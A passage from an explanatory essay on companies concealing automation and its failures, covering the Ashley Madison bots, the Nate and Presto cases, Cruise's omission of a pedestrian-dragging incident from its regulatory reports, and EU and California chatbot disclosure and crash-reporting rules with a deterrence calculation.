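Sometimes the public learns of hidden automation only through a crime. In 2015, hackers published internal data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and journalists found evidence that bots had posed as women to message male customers. In 2016, the site's owner paid $1.6 million to settle federal and state charges over fake profiles and poor data security.

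Other firms have passed off human work as AI. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with defrauding investors. They alleged that workers in the Philippines manually completed purchases that the founder said AI had made. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled the public about its drive-through ordering system, which needed human help with most orders. The commission did not fine the company.

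These firms hid human workers mainly from investors, who pay more for a business that can grow without hiring. Customers often prefer to deal with a person, so a company could have reason to exaggerate its automation to shareholders and play it down to customers on the phone. Comparing the two accounts would be an easy way to find firms worth investigating.

### What Cruise left out

A driverless taxi company can hide what its car did, though it cannot pretend that an employee was driving. The best-documented case is Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco.

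On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, by video the next morning. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part failed to play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. The company sent NHTSA the full video the same day. NHTSA says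 it found the omission by watching that video, which it had requested.

Cruise repeated the omission in its ten-day report on 11 October. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company (2024). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV said Cruise had not told it about the dragging, which it learned of from NHTSA. Cruise replied that it had shown DMV officials the full video several times on 3 October, Bloomberg News reported.

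Within days Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, a step it said was meant to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). The chief executive resigned in November. By January 2024 the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report found that managers had been fixated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the original collision. They told journalists and officials about the hit-and-run driver and left out the dragging. The law firm found no evidence of a deliberate plan to deceive, though Cruise later accepted responsibility for the criminal charge of filing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise's managers seem to have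 feared the kind of blame that De Freitas and colleagues found, for a crash their car did not cause. In trying to avoid it, they left out the dragging, for which blame was fair.

### The crash or the omission

The table separates what Cruise paid for the crash from what it paid for its reports. The settlement figure comes from press reports.

| Cost to Cruise | Amount | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman | $8 million to $12 million | Crash |
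| Software recall of all 950 cars | Not published | Crash |
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1,500,000 | Omission |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | Omission |
| Penalty from California's utilities regulator | $112,500 | Omission |
| Loss of California permits | Its main market | Both |

The omission cost about $2.1 million in penalties, far less than the settlement. The permits were worth much more than either, and in its order California cited both the omission and the danger that the cars would respond unsafely to an injured pedestrian.

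The DMV knew about the collision almost at once but let Cruise's cars keep running for three weeks, and suspended the permits only after it learned about the dragging. The collision alone was therefore probably not enough to cause the suspension. But the dragging was itself a serious software failure, so an honest report on 3 October might have brought the same suspension sooner.

The omission seems to have done lasting damage. Newsday reported that Cruise recalled its cars to update the software about a month after the crash, but fixing the fault could not restore trust in the company. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the driving system to four of them, all concerning low-speed crashes. NHTSA required it to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, among other things. Cruise had to persuade regulators to believe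 its safety data before it could use that data to argue for its permits.

Even so, the omission does not fully explain Cruise's collapse. Cruise was already spending heavily, and General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding when it gave up the business. Uber also left the business within three years of its fatal crash in Tempe, without a comparable reporting scandal.

### Disclosure duties in December 2026

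Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. It requires developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that users are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that reduced lost sales in Luo's experiment. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give older systems more time, but only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

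Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. A publisher doesn't need the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. As with insurers' refusals, a signature may be enough to count as review, and the publisher could then leave the label off.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, and state laws differ. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something. Governor Newsom signed a broader law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), on 28 September 2026. The law bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human, and requires a clear notice if a reasonable customer might be misled. Customers must be able to ask for a human agent,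 and the firm must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a misled customer cannot sue under it. Its requirements apply from January 2027. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) says of chatbots that "everybody hates them", which suggests that everyday frustration did more to produce the law than any particular failure.

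California's other AI disclosure laws mostly address different problems. Its law on companion chatbots excludes bots used solely for customer service, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The state's AI Transparency Act covers generated content, and Mayer Brown (2025) reports that lawmakers delayed it to 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment shifted its emphasis from visible labels to embedded marks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). These marks may help a journalist with the right software expose a firm, but ordinary customers will not see them. Maine and Utah also restrict bots that could mislead customers, according to Aissist, which sells chatbots.

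Crash reporting rules force a firm to tell a regulator about a failure. At the time of the Cruise crash, NHTSA required operators of automated cars to report specified crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day. In 2025 the agency extended the deadline for the most serious crashes to five days. Each day without a required report counts as a separate violation. The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in other fields include a duty on developers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. No comparable duty covers an airline whose chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund rule.

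### How the rules change the gain from hiding

A rule can discourage firms from hiding automation by raising the penalty or making discovery more likely. In the worked example, the firm loses an extra $1 million if the hidden machine is discovered after an accident. If it must also pay a fine of *F* million dollars, the chance of discovery must be below 0.21/(1 + *F*) for hiding the machine to cost less than using staff.

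| Fine on discovery | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| $10,000, one repeat violation in California | 20.8% |
| $2 million, Cruise's two federal penalties | 7% |
| About $10 million, 1,000 violations in California | 1.9% |
| €15 million, the EU's fixed maximum | About 1% |

In this example, California's law has little effect if a prosecutor counts one violation, but a large effect if every misleading conversation counts as a separate one. The statute does not define a violation, so courts may have to decide how to count them. The maximum European fine would deter almost any firm that expected to pay it, but regulators seldom impose the maximum.

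Crash reporting rules mainly make regulators more likely to discover a car's part in a crash. If a regulator sees the video after nine crashes in ten, hiding the car's part would not be worthwhile for a firm even without a fine. Cruise's penalties were small for a company its size, and the reporting rule worked because it made Cruise hand over video that a regulator then watched.

A firm could obey every chatbot disclosure law and still pass off a machine's bad decisions as an employee's. These laws require firms to tell customers when they are chatting with a bot, but generally not to reveal that software refused a refund when the letter carries an employee's name. European data protection law requires firms to tell people about fully automated decisions with serious effects, but refusing a $60 refund would probably not count.

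### Concealment that nobody discovers

Researchers can count only the firms whose hidden automation was exposed. The known cases were uncovered by customers who compared notes, journalists, hackers and a regulator with a video. These cases show how concealment fails, but they over-represent careless or unlucky firms, so researchers can't use them to estimate whether one firm in a hundred hides its bots or one in three.

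Twilio's *Your customers don't hate AI* reports that 81% of brands believe they disclose their AI agent's identity, but only 22% of consumers say that AI identifies itself immediately, according to Aissist's account of the same survey. Both companies sell software for talking to customers. Consumers may miss a notice or remember a different company, so the gap doesn't prove that firms are lying.

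California's new law offers a better test. Researchers could contact several hundred firms on either side of the $500 million threshold, before and after 1 January 2027, and record how many disclose that they are using a bot. If disclosure became more common only above the threshold, some large firms had probably been hiding their bots. The test would still miss any firm whose bot sounded human enough to fool the researchers. Suppliers of voice bots could fill that gap, because they can see which clients have switched off the bot's opening disclosure. Researchers would need suppliers to share those settings voluntarily, though a prosecutor could demand them.
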